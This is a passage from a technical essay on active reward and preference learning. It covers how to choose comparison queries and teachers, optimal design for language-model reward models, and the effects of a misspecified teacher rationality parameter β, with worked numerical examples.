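Counting predicted winners ignores how confident each model is. Suppose half the models score one clip 0.01 higher than the other, and half score it 0.01 lower. Disagreement is then at its maximum of 0.25, but a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1 would pick the better clip only 50.25 per cent of the time, so the answer would provide about 0.00002 bits of information. Disagreement is also a coarse measure when the ensemble is small. Five models can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives three possible scores for 150,000 pairs.

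Zhou and Biyik found a way to use information gain with small neural networks. After a short initial training run, they restrict the network to the 200 combinations of its parameters that changed most during that run. They represent the agent's belief about these 200 numbers as a normal distribution. After each answer, they update it with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The agent can then draw any number of reward models from this distribution without training each one separately.

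One study compared this method with four others, including an ensemble of five networks, on 12 simulated tasks such as walking, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. Each system started with 8 answers and then asked 60 questions. The simulated teacher followed the Bradley–Terry model and gave a wrong answer about 5 to 15 per cent of the time. The study measured how well each system predicted answers to other questions, and repeated every test with random questions.

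Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random helped the ensemble most, raising its normalized score by 0.12. It raised the scores of two other methods by 0.03 and 0.04. The improvement for Zhou and Biyik's own method was only 0.01, which was not statistically significant, and the remaining method did slightly worse. Their method still beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used information gain, so it would have stayed ahead with random questions. Choosing questions by disagreement or plain entropy gave the two best methods no advantage over random questions.

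Zhou and Biyik also tested all five methods on preferences from crowd workers. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because their method assumes a single teacher, while the workers wanted different things. The workers' mistakes may also not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

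Better predictions did not clearly lead to better decisions either. Policies trained on the reward models that each method learned from its chosen questions performed similarly, all matching or falling slightly below a policy trained on the true rewards. Once a reward model is good enough to produce the right behaviour, further accuracy adds no utility for that task.

### Optimal design for language models

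Many reward models for language models have a simpler form. As Liu and colleagues explain, the language model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers (4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters), and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. If only the weights are unknown, learning from comparisons is a logistic regression on *z*, the difference between the lists for the two replies being compared. Researchers can then use *optimal design*, a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take.

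The central quantity is the *Fisher information matrix*, which adds up what the comparisons reveal about the weights:

H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the first reply wins. *D-optimal* design chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of H, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. *G-optimal* design chooses comparisons that minimize the largest value of zᵀH⁻¹z, which is the variance of the predicted difference in reward for the pair the agent is least sure about.

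Two identical replies have z = 0 and add nothing to H, so these criteria avoid the failure of volume removal. They give the most weight to pairs of replies that differ in content but are about equally good. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the teacher is equally likely to choose either reply and 0.007 when the rewards differ by 5/β. A nearly even choice between different options can be informative because it shows how the teacher trades one feature against another. Someone who can barely choose between a fast, expensive car and a slow, cheap one has revealed roughly what speed is worth to her, though it may take several answers to establish that she is nearly indifferent.

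Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both criteria measure how wide the agent's uncertainty is but not where it lies. Suppose the agent is confident that one pair of replies differs in reward by between 1 and 5, and another by between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is wider, so G-optimal design would concentrate on that pair. But the agent already knows which reply in the first pair is better, and doesn't know this for the second.

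Their greedy rule instead asks about the pair with the most *remaining uncertainty*:

Remaining uncertainty = half the width of the range − |estimated difference|

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the settled pair and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the open one. In one theoretical case, there are *d* separate comparisons, one with a small difference in reward, ε, and the rest with a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a method based only on width needs d/ε² answers to get every comparison right, while the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the width-based method needs 10,000 answers and the greedy rule needs 200.

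Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless replies, selecting 50 comparisons at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. The rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than five other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving. *Uncertainty sampling*, which always asks about the pair with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly but nearly caught up.

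They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models rated the greedy rule's choices higher on average, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

The greedy rule is designed to predict the preferred reply correctly in every pair, so it gives a mistake about a near tie the same weight as a mistake about a large difference. Settling a difference of 0.01 takes roughly 100 times as many answers as settling a difference of 0.1, but prevents a mistake that loses only a tenth as much utility. An agent that maximized utility gain would usually leave such ties unresolved. Zhao and Jun say they don't know how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it, and they leave a criterion aimed at that final result to future work.

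### Why obvious comparisons can be good training data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured that final result directly. For each prompt, they collected replies from 30 open-weight language models, and an ensemble estimated each reply's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection method then picked two replies for a judge to compare. The judge, also a language model, scored each reply for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions.

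The researchers used each resulting dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which had a mean score of 0.506 on four language-model benchmarks and 0.290 on a reward-model benchmark.

| Method | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
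| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two replies that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double Reversed Thompson Sampling | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Replies from a large and a small model of the same family | +0.137 | +0.100 |

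InfoMax is the closest of these to the measures above, though it uses the width of a confidence interval rather than entropy. It produced a worse fine-tuned model than random selection did. Its reward model was slightly better, but the difference was within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to chance. The two methods that select for large gaps, Double Reversed Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB, produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000.

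Under a Boltzmann model, this seems backwards. If the agent is confident that one reply is better by 5/β, it expects the annotator to agree more than 99 per cent of the time, so her answer provides almost no information.

This is partly because answers about near ties make poor labels. If two replies differ by 0.2/β, a Boltzmann-rational annotator picks the worse one 45 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such comparisons, 55 push the language model in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, for a net of 10. If the replies differ by 5/β, the net is about 99. Melikidze and colleagues similarly argue that large gaps give a less noisy training signal. They found that methods designed to find the best reply, such as Double Thompson Sampling, often paired two strong replies.

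Information gain measures how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty of the model that selects the questions, but the data are then used to train a different model. The ensemble may already predict confidently that one reply is much better, while the language model being fine-tuned does not yet produce replies like it. A comparison can therefore help with training even if it is useless for updating the agent's belief.

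In such cases, the developer may not need to ask the annotator at all. DeltaQwen uses no judge and assumes that the larger model's reply is better, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model in the table. Most of the value came from the pair of replies, because anyone could have guessed which reply was better. But the same data were much worse than random comparisons for training a reward model, and DeltaQwen also did poorly with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute both of these poor results to a lack of variety, since DeltaQwen always compares the same two models.

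## Choosing between teachers with different error rates

When several people could answer a question, the agent must choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) points out that three studies of language models treated all their annotators as one teacher, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time.

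Some of that disagreement may arise because people want different things. But if all the teachers have the same utility function and differ only in how often they err, the kind of mistakes they make determines whether the agent should always prefer the most reliable one.

### Constant error

In the running example, an answer from a teacher who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 3, and an answer from one who errs 30 per cent of the time is worth 1. With constant error, the first teacher is worth at least as much in every other decision too, because the agent can make her answers as unreliable as the second teacher's and then act as it would have with the second teacher. If it flips each of her answers with probability 0.25, the result is wrong 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30 per cent of the time. With more than two options, it can replace some of her answers with random picks instead.

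*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proves the general result that if adding randomness to one source of evidence can reproduce another, the first is at least as useful in every decision. The same is true of repeated independent answers, so ten answers from the better teacher are at least as useful as ten from the worse one.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a modern proof of the converse: if the second source is not a scrambled version of the first, the second is strictly more useful for some decision and some starting belief.

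Even when error rates are constant, a less reliable teacher can be the better choice. Suppose asking the 10 per cent teacher costs 2.5 and asking the 30 per cent teacher costs 0.2. One answer then gives a net gain of 0.5 from the first teacher and 0.8 from the second. Three independent answers from the second teacher are worth 1.84 together, for a net gain of 1.24.

### Why a noisier teacher can be worth more

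A Boltzmann-rational teacher's mistakes can show how strongly she prefers one option to another, such as coffee to tea, whereas a perfect teacher's answers show only which one she prefers.

Suppose an agent is booking a flight. It knows that, ignoring price, its teacher prefers flight A, which is direct, to flight B. The difference is worth either 1 or 10 to her, with equal probability, and A costs 4 more in the same units. If the agent books A without asking, its expected gain over B is 0.5 × (1 − 4) + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 1.5. If it knew the difference, it would book A only when the difference is 10, and its expected gain would be 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3, so full knowledge is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

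The agent asks which flight she would rather take, leaving the price aside. A perfect teacher always says "A", which the agent already knew, so her answer is worth nothing. A teacher with β = 0.5 says "B" 37.8 per cent of the time if the difference is 1, but only 0.7 per cent of the time if it is 10. After hearing "B", the agent is 98 per cent sure that the difference is small, and it books the cheaper flight. This saves 3 when the difference is 1 and loses 6 when it is 10, so one answer is worth

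0.5 × 0.378 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.0067 × 6 ≈ 0.55

| β | Says "B" if the difference is 1 | Says "B" if the difference is 10 | Value of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 11.9% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.7% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.005% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 11.9% | almost zero | 0.18 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The best teacher for this question has a β of about 0.44. A less reliable teacher makes too many mistakes even when the difference is large, and a more reliable one makes too few when it is small. If the teacher with β = 0.5 answers several times and her mistakes are independent, two answers are worth 0.88 and five are worth 1.26, whereas the perfect teacher's answers are worth nothing however many times the agent asks.

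This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem. The perfect teacher gives the same answer whether the difference is large or small, so scrambling its answers can't make "B" more common when the difference is small.

The noisier teacher has the advantage here only because the question leaves out the price. If the agent asks "Would you pay 4 extra for flight A?", the perfect teacher's answer is worth the full 1.5. The answer from the teacher with β = 0.5 is worth 1.08, twice as much as before but less than the perfect teacher's. This agrees with Viappiani and Boutilier's comparison of the best questions to ask each kind of teacher.

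The advantage also depends on the teacher making fewer mistakes as the difference grows. The agent doesn't need the exact logistic formula, but it does need a roughly correct estimate of how quickly mistakes become rarer. Suppose the teacher says "B" 20 per cent of the time whatever the difference, because she isn't paying attention. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 will still switch to flight B whenever she says so. It calculates an expected gain of 0.55 from asking, but on average it loses 0.2 × (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3) = 0.3.

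### Asking the most informative teacher

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing among Boltzmann-rational teachers. The agent knows every teacher's β and tries to learn the weights in a reward function that is a weighted sum of features. At each step, it receives a random pair of items, chooses a teacher to compare them, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

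To choose the teacher, the agent predicts how accurate its belief would be after each possible answer. Barnett and colleagues use two measures of error:

Mean squared error = Σ P(w) × (distance from w to the true weights)²

Log loss = −log P(true weights)

The sum is over the possible weights *w*, and becomes an integral when they vary continuously. Since the agent doesn't know the true weights, it computes each teacher's expected error by averaging over its current belief about the weights and over the answers a teacher with that β would give. It then asks the teacher with the lowest expected error. Minimizing expected log loss is equivalent to maximizing expected information gain, with the agent choosing a teacher instead of a question.

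Barnett and colleagues rejected volume removal because they thought it favoured teachers with a high β. But as Sadigh and colleagues defined it, volume removal would give the top score to a teacher who answers at random (β = 0).

A teacher with a higher β is better when the agent's belief about the difference between two items is a normal distribution centred on zero, because the agent still needs to learn which item is preferable. The same is true when the belief is very wide. But when the agent is fairly sure which item is better and its belief is narrow, a teacher with a β of about 1 can be the most informative, because her mistakes help show how large the difference is.

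They also prove that the agent's belief converges on the true weights after enough random questions, provided that every teacher's β is positive and finite and the agent starts with a nonzero probability on the true weights. On average, each answer shifts the odds towards the true weights and away from any others that predict different answer frequencies. The proof also holds if the agent picks teachers at random, so it isn't evidence for the selection rule.

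The theorem excludes perfect teachers because doubling all the weights leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged, so no number of perfect answers can reveal how large the weights are overall.

Barnett and colleagues tested the rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had a cleanliness score and a spiciness score from 1 to 10, and either was or wasn't vegan-friendly. Each of these three features had a weight between −10 and 10, and the agent initially treated all combinations on a grid of weights as equally likely. The agent had 21 teachers to choose from, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions. The researchers repeated this 100 times with different true weights.

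When the agent chose which teacher to ask, it learned the weights more accurately than when it always asked the most reliable teacher, asked one at random, or always asked the teacher with β = 1. This was true whether it minimized squared error or log loss. The most informative β fell as the agent learned more. The agent first asked reliable teachers to find out which features were good or bad, and then noisier ones to find out by how much.

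The test's design favours noisy teachers. If the weight on cleanliness is 5 and two otherwise identical restaurants differ by 3 points in cleanliness, their rewards differ by 15. Even a teacher with β = 0.5 would choose the worse one less than once in 1,000 times, so most of the 21 teachers were close to perfect on a typical question. If the teachers often made mistakes, the agent would have less reason to avoid the most reliable one.

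### A more accurate belief or a better decision

Barnett and colleagues measured the accuracy of the agent's belief rather than the quality of its recommendations. A more accurate belief may not lead to a better recommendation. Suppose both flights in the earlier example cost the same. The agent should then book flight A whatever the difference is, so no answer can increase its utility. Yet one answer from the teacher with β = 0.5 reduces the expected squared error of the agent's belief about the difference by 22 per cent, while a perfect teacher's answer does not reduce it at all. An agent following their rule would therefore ask the noisier teacher, even though the answer could not improve its decision.

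If the agent only has to choose between the two items in the question, and the teacher considers everything relevant, no teacher is worth more than a perfect one, whose answer always identifies the better item. A higher β is never worse in this case, because the expected loss from the teacher's mistakes falls as β rises, however much the items differ.

The size of a difference matters when the agent has to weigh it against something the question left out, such as a price, a risk, or a third option that is better in one respect and worse in another. Barnett and colleagues' random questions often leave out something like this, because the restaurants in a question need not be the ones the agent is choosing between. But the overall size of the weights never affects which restaurant is best, so at least some of the accuracy that only noisy teachers can provide doesn't help the agent recommend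 a restaurant.

### Learning trade-offs from uncertain choices

A perfect teacher can also reveal how much she cares about something if she has to act without knowing all the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Every doctor would treat a patient who is certainly having one, so we can't learn from that decision how a particular doctor weighs the possible mistakes. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the decision depends on whether she is more worried about missing a heart attack or treating someone unnecessarily.

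Let *c* be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat a sick one. If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, treating has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*c* and not treating has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *c*). Treating has the lower expected loss when *q* is greater than *c*, so the doctor treats patients whose risk is above *c*. If she treats patients with a 20 per cent risk but not those with a 10 per cent risk, *c* lies between 0.1 and 0.2, which means she regards a missed heart attack as four to nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

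Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions an observer needs to see. To estimate *c* to within ε, it is enough to see one patient whose risk is just above the threshold and one whose risk is just below it, each within ε. If patients are spread around the threshold with density *p*, the chance that *m* patients include none on a given side is at most exp(−pεm). The observer therefore has a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing both after

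m ≥ log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the observer needs 738. When every diagnosis is certain, *p* is zero and no number of decisions will do.

The doctor doesn't have to use all the evidence. If she uses only blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same formula applies to how she decides from those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which evidence she uses, the required number of decisions grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

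These results assume that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the true diagnosis, and that the doctor chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss among those she considers. If both assumptions hold, an agent can learn trade-offs without needing the teacher to make random mistakes.

### Teachers with different specialities

The most reliable teacher on one subject may be unreliable on another. In *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), each teacher's β depends on the question. It peaks at 1 for comparisons in her speciality and falls towards zero for comparisons further from it. Some questions compare clips from two different specialities, and no teacher answers these well.

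Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested four simulated teachers with PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from comparisons of clips. One version picked a teacher at random for each question, and the others picked the teacher with the highest β for that question. They also compared choosing questions by disagreement within an ensemble, by how similar the two clips were, and by a mixture of both methods. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

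| Teacher | Question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Mixture | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best-qualified teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The improvement in balancing a pole is less certain, because individual runs varied about as much as the two averages differed. Asking about similar clips keeps each question within one speciality. On the pole task, however, it reduced the reward, possibly because the clips were too similar for the answers to be informative.

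The agent in these tests knew exactly how reliable each teacher was on every question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. The tests also don't show that choosing the teacher with the highest β is always best, because the only alternative tested was a teacher chosen at random, who often knew very little about the question.

### Deciding when to ask and whom

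Barnett and colleagues' agent only learns, and never has to act or pay for an answer. Freedman and colleagues combine the three problems in the *hidden utility bandit*, a model they first described in 2023. At each step, the agent either chooses an option, whose result has a utility it can't observe, or pays a teacher to compare two random results. Their method, *Active Teacher Selection*, treats this problem as a POMDP and simulates possible futures to decide what to do next.

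In their main example, the agent recommends conferences to a student who finds some types of paper more relevant than others. An application paper is worth 8 to her, a benchmark paper 5 and a theory paper 1. Papers at one conference are 80 per cent application and 20 per cent theory, averaging 6.6. Papers at another are 20 per cent application and 80 per cent benchmark, averaging 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The student's ranking of the three types is the same in both cases, so a perfect teacher could not tell the agent which conference to recommend.

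The agent can ask three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues argue that the professor with β of 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β of 50, because the frequency of her mistakes reveals how much better one option is than another. This is true in principle, but she is too unreliable for it to help much. She prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75 per cent of the time if they are worth 3 more, and 50.25 per cent of the time if they are worth 1 more. The agent would need roughly 100,000 answers to distinguish these two rates reliably, and each run lasted only 1,000 steps.

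Freedman and colleagues averaged their results over 25 runs on each of 20 such problems. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest reward and learned the student's preferences most accurately. A version that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to find the best conference. Active Teacher Selection also beat agents that gathered feedback for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, but those agents relied on the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers were barely better than random. The experiment shows that avoiding useless teachers helps, but it doesn't show that a noisy teacher can be better than an accurate one.

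In a second experiment, the agent gave simulated patients one of two vaccines or none, and the "teachers" were ways of testing for COVID-19. A symptom survey had an estimated β of 0.36 and cost $1.20, an antigen test had 1.32 and cost $42, and a laboratory PCR test had 2.54 and cost $62. Active Teacher Selection found the better vaccine with fewer tests than the agents with a fixed learning period. But an agent that chose among the three treatments at random and never tested anyone earned a slightly higher reward. The tests helped to identify the best vaccine, which was one aim of the trial, but their benefit during the trial did not cover their cost.

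Freedman and colleagues estimated these values of β from published figures on the tests' accuracy. They prove that the agent can estimate a teacher's β from how often she picks the worse of two items if it already knows how much the items differ. Otherwise, it can estimate β only up to an unknown scale. In the flight example, a teacher who says "B" 37.8 per cent of the time could have a β of 0.5 and a difference of 1, or a β of 0.05 and a difference of 10. The agent should book the cheaper flight in the first case and the direct one in the second, so it can use her error rate to choose between them only if it has another way to know how reliable she is.

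## When the assumed error rate is wrong

An agent can have the right kind of model of its teacher but assume the wrong error rate. In the running example, A is worth 10 with probability 0.6, and otherwise B is worth 10. Following the teacher's answer gains 4 − 10ε on average, where ε is her true error rate. But the agent doesn't know the true rate, so it asks and follows the answer whenever the rate it assumes is below 40 per cent.

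| Assumed error rate | Gain the agent expects | Actual gain if she errs 10% | Actual gain if she errs 30% | Actual gain if she errs 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 40% or more | 0, so it never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that assumes a 10 per cent error rate expects to gain 3 from asking any teacher. If the teacher actually errs 45 per cent of the time, the agent loses 0.5 on average by asking. When she says "B", the agent becomes 86 per cent sure that B is better and switches to it, but the true probability is only 45 per cent. Asking can therefore leave the agent worse off on average, even though the expected gain is never negative under its own model.

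An agent that assumes an error rate of 40 per cent or more never asks, and forgoes a gain of 3 if the true rate is 10 per cent. It also never hears an answer that might correct its assumption. An agent that does ask would still be slow to discover that its assumed rate is wrong. It would hear "A" 58 per cent of the time if the error rate were 10 per cent and 51 per cent of the time if it were 45 per cent, so it would need hundreds of such questions to distinguish the two rates.

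If the agent can ask the same question several times, a wrong error rate also affects when it stops. Suppose it assumes 10 per cent, the true rate is 30 per cent, and the teacher has just said "B". The agent calculates that one more answer is worth 0.43, but the true value is 0.91. If an answer must be worth more than 0.6 to justify asking, the agent stops when it should ask again. It overvalued the first question, at 3 instead of 1, and undervalues the next one because it trusts the answer it already has too much.

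### Wrong values of β in a grid world

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a wrong β matters when an agent learns a reward function. Their agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid with squares of four colours, and each colour has a reward that the agent doesn't know. The goal is the bottom-right corner. The teacher gives demonstrations, compares trajectories, or chooses when to stop the agent. The agent considers 1,000 candidate reward functions, all scaled to the same size.

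The simulated teacher first gave five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions that the agent knew, so that the agent could estimate β. She then gave five pieces of feedback on a reward function that the agent didn't know. Ghosal and colleagues compared an agent that used the estimated β with one that always assumed β = 1 and one that knew the true β. They measured *regret*, scaled so that 0 means the agent does as well as if it knew the true rewards and 1 means it does no better than a random policy.

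When the teacher was much noisier than β = 1 implies, the agent that used this default had clearly higher regret than the agent that estimated β and the agent that knew the true value. When she was more reliable, the default did little harm. It made the agent's reward estimates less accurate, but they led to similar behaviour. The agent that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew the true value.

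Three propositions in the paper aim to explain why overestimating β does more harm:

1. If the teacher always chooses the best option, the true reward function is among those that best explain her choices, whatever β the agent assumes.
2. The agent becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
3. If the teacher makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

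The first claim is not true in general, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the logistic formula. Suppose a teacher who always picks the option she values more values coffee over tea by 0.1, and the agent considers both this difference and a difference of 1. If the agent assumes a β of 1, her choice of coffee has a probability of 52 per cent under the true difference and 73 per cent under the wrong one, so her choice favours the wrong one. It is still true that, for any positive β the agent assumes, a correct comparison favours functions that rank the two options correctly over functions that rank them the wrong way round.

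The proof of the second proposition covers only β = 0, where the agent learns nothing, and the limit of infinite β, where it treats the teacher as error-free. The running example uses values in between. After the answer "B", an agent that assumes a 30 per cent error rate assigns a probability of 61 per cent to B being better. With an assumed rate of 1 per cent, that probability rises to 98.5 per cent.

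The third proposition explains the harm. If choosing the worse option loses 10, a mistaken answer counts 9 to 1 against the truth when the agent assumes β = 0.22. Doubling the assumed β squares those odds, giving 81 to 1, and assuming β = 1 raises them to about 22,000 to 1. If the agent's other questions involve smaller differences, it would need a great many correct answers to outweigh that one mistake.

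### Simulated biases

People also make errors that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases, in each case with a teacher who chose Boltzmann-rationally, with β = 1, according to distorted long-term values:

- A *myopic* teacher discounts future rewards too heavily.
- A teacher with *extremal* bias gives too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. In the limit, she cares only about the highest reward on the way.
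- An *optimistic* teacher overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a pessimistic one underestimates it.

When the agent learned from demonstrations, estimating β reduced regret for myopic and extremal teachers but not for optimistic ones. With a teacher who was both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 when the agent knew the exact biases. The margins of error were around 0.1, so the last two figures are too close to distinguish. For myopic teachers, estimating β also helped substantially when the feedback was comparisons, but only slightly when it was stopping the robot.

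A lower β helps with a biased teacher because it makes the agent trust her less, but the agent still doesn't know in which direction she errs. For optimistic teachers, the best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so a β estimated on known rewards transferred poorly to the next task. When the teacher was very optimistic or myopic, all the candidate reward functions explained the demonstrations about equally well, so no choice of β could recover the right one.

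### Choosing questions and interpreting answers

The assumed β also affects which kind of feedback the agent requests. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the expected information gain of the best available query of each kind, assuming the teacher was equally reliable at every kind. Demonstrations were the most informative when she was reliable, and comparisons when she was noisy.

A demonstrator can choose any possible behaviour, so her choice reveals a lot about the reward function if she is reliable. But a noisy demonstrator will often do something middling that would make sense under many reward functions. A comparison can avoid this by limiting her to two options, chosen so that either answer is informative.

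To separate the two uses of β, the researchers gave the agent either the correct or the default value for choosing queries, and independently for interpreting the answers, which makes four combinations. They tested different sets of true values:

| Assumed β | True β: demonstrations, comparisons, stopping | Where the correct β mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for all | 0.1, 10, 1 | Choosing queries |
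| 10 for all | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | Interpreting answers |

In the first case, the agent underestimated how reliable comparisons were, so it failed to ask for the most useful feedback. When it did ask for comparisons, interpreting them with too low a β did little damage. In the second case, the agent mostly asked for demonstrations whichever β values it used, but with the default values it gave them far too much weight. In the third case, the agent overestimated every β and comparisons were the most reliable type of feedback. It then needed the correct values both to choose feedback and to interpret it.

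Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. The researchers made demonstrations deliberately hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the robot keep sliding if the player did nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers estimated β from four reward functions and tested the estimate on the fifth.

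Using the estimated β instead of β = 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and improved learning most when the agent chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The tests used 35 trials from only seven people, so the trials weren't independent and the p-values are probably too low. The participants were also following a scoring table rather than expressing their own preferences.

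### Whether to assume a low β

Ghosal and colleagues recommend that designers who can't estimate β accurately should err towards underestimating it. In the running example, an agent that underestimates β by too much never asks, and loses the chance to gain 3.

The advice comes from experiments that measured regret after a fixed number of answers. The agent didn't have to decide whether to ask, and the researchers acknowledge that they ignored the time and mental effort that feedback takes. Under those conditions, an agent that assumes too low a β just learns less from each answer. Their test with highly reliable comparisons shows that underestimating β can do real harm when the agent has to choose its queries.

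Which mistake is worse also depends on how good the agent's present guess is. In the running example, following a perfect teacher's answer gains 4, while following a random answer loses only 1, so distrusting a good teacher is the worse mistake. But if the agent is already 90 per cent sure that A is better, following the teacher's answer gains 1 − 10ε, which is at most 1 and falls to −4 if she answers at random. Assuming a low β is safer in that case.

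An agent that is unsure about the error rate can average over the possibilities instead of deliberately assuming a rate that is too high or too low. For a single answer, it should average the error probabilities, not the values of β. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 1. At stakes of 10, the teacher errs 37.8 per cent of the time if β is 0.05 and almost never if β is 1, for an average of 18.9 per cent. That corresponds to a β of about 0.15, although the average β is 0.525. The agent ends up with a low β, as Ghosal and colleagues advise, but it still expects to gain 2.1 by asking, so it asks.

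### Estimating the error rate

Repeating questions is one way to estimate a constant error rate ε. If the teacher's mistakes are independent, she gives the same answer twice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². This probability is 82 per cent for an error rate of 10 per cent, 58 per cent for 30 per cent and 50.5 per cent for 45 per cent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, in which people compared two replies from a language model. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, which corresponds to an error rate of 20 per cent. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be between about 12 and 31 per cent. In the running example, one answer would be worth 2.8 at the lower rate and 0.9 at the higher. The estimate is also too low if people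 repeat their mistakes, and too high if some of them changed their minds.

Judgements that one reply was only slightly better than another were particularly inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models using only the "much better" judgements. The greater inconsistency on close comparisons fits Boltzmann rationality better than a constant error rate.

In calibration, the method Ghosal and colleagues used, the teacher answers questions about rewards the agent already knows. If she chooses the worse of two options in 2 out of 20 comparisons, and the options always differ by 10, the best estimate of β is log(18/2)/10, or about 0.22. With only 20 comparisons, however, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, and β from 0.44 down to 0.08. Demonstrations can narrow these ranges faster because each one contains many choices.

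In the simulations, the estimated β was off by only about 0.05 on average, but the agent used four times as much feedback to learn β as it then used to learn the reward function. This is worthwhile if the teacher's reliability stays the same over many tasks. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an experimenter can get someone to adopt a known reward function. People may also make different mistakes when they apply a scoring table than when they judge what they want.

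Developers seldom estimate β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods for training language models still treat β as fixed, and proposes varying it between comparisons according to how reliable the answer is likely to be.

### When choices reveal only a product

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that an agent could also estimate β while it learns the reward function, without a calibration phase. This is difficult because, as in the flight example, choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in reward. Repeating the question only measures the same product more precisely. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in games with several players.

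For some purposes, a wrong β doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with unlimited data and a wrong β still learns a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. If it assumes twice the true β, it fits the data by halving every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. By contrast, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even a tiny mistake about the teacher's discount factor, or about how actions change the environment, can lead to a very different reward function.

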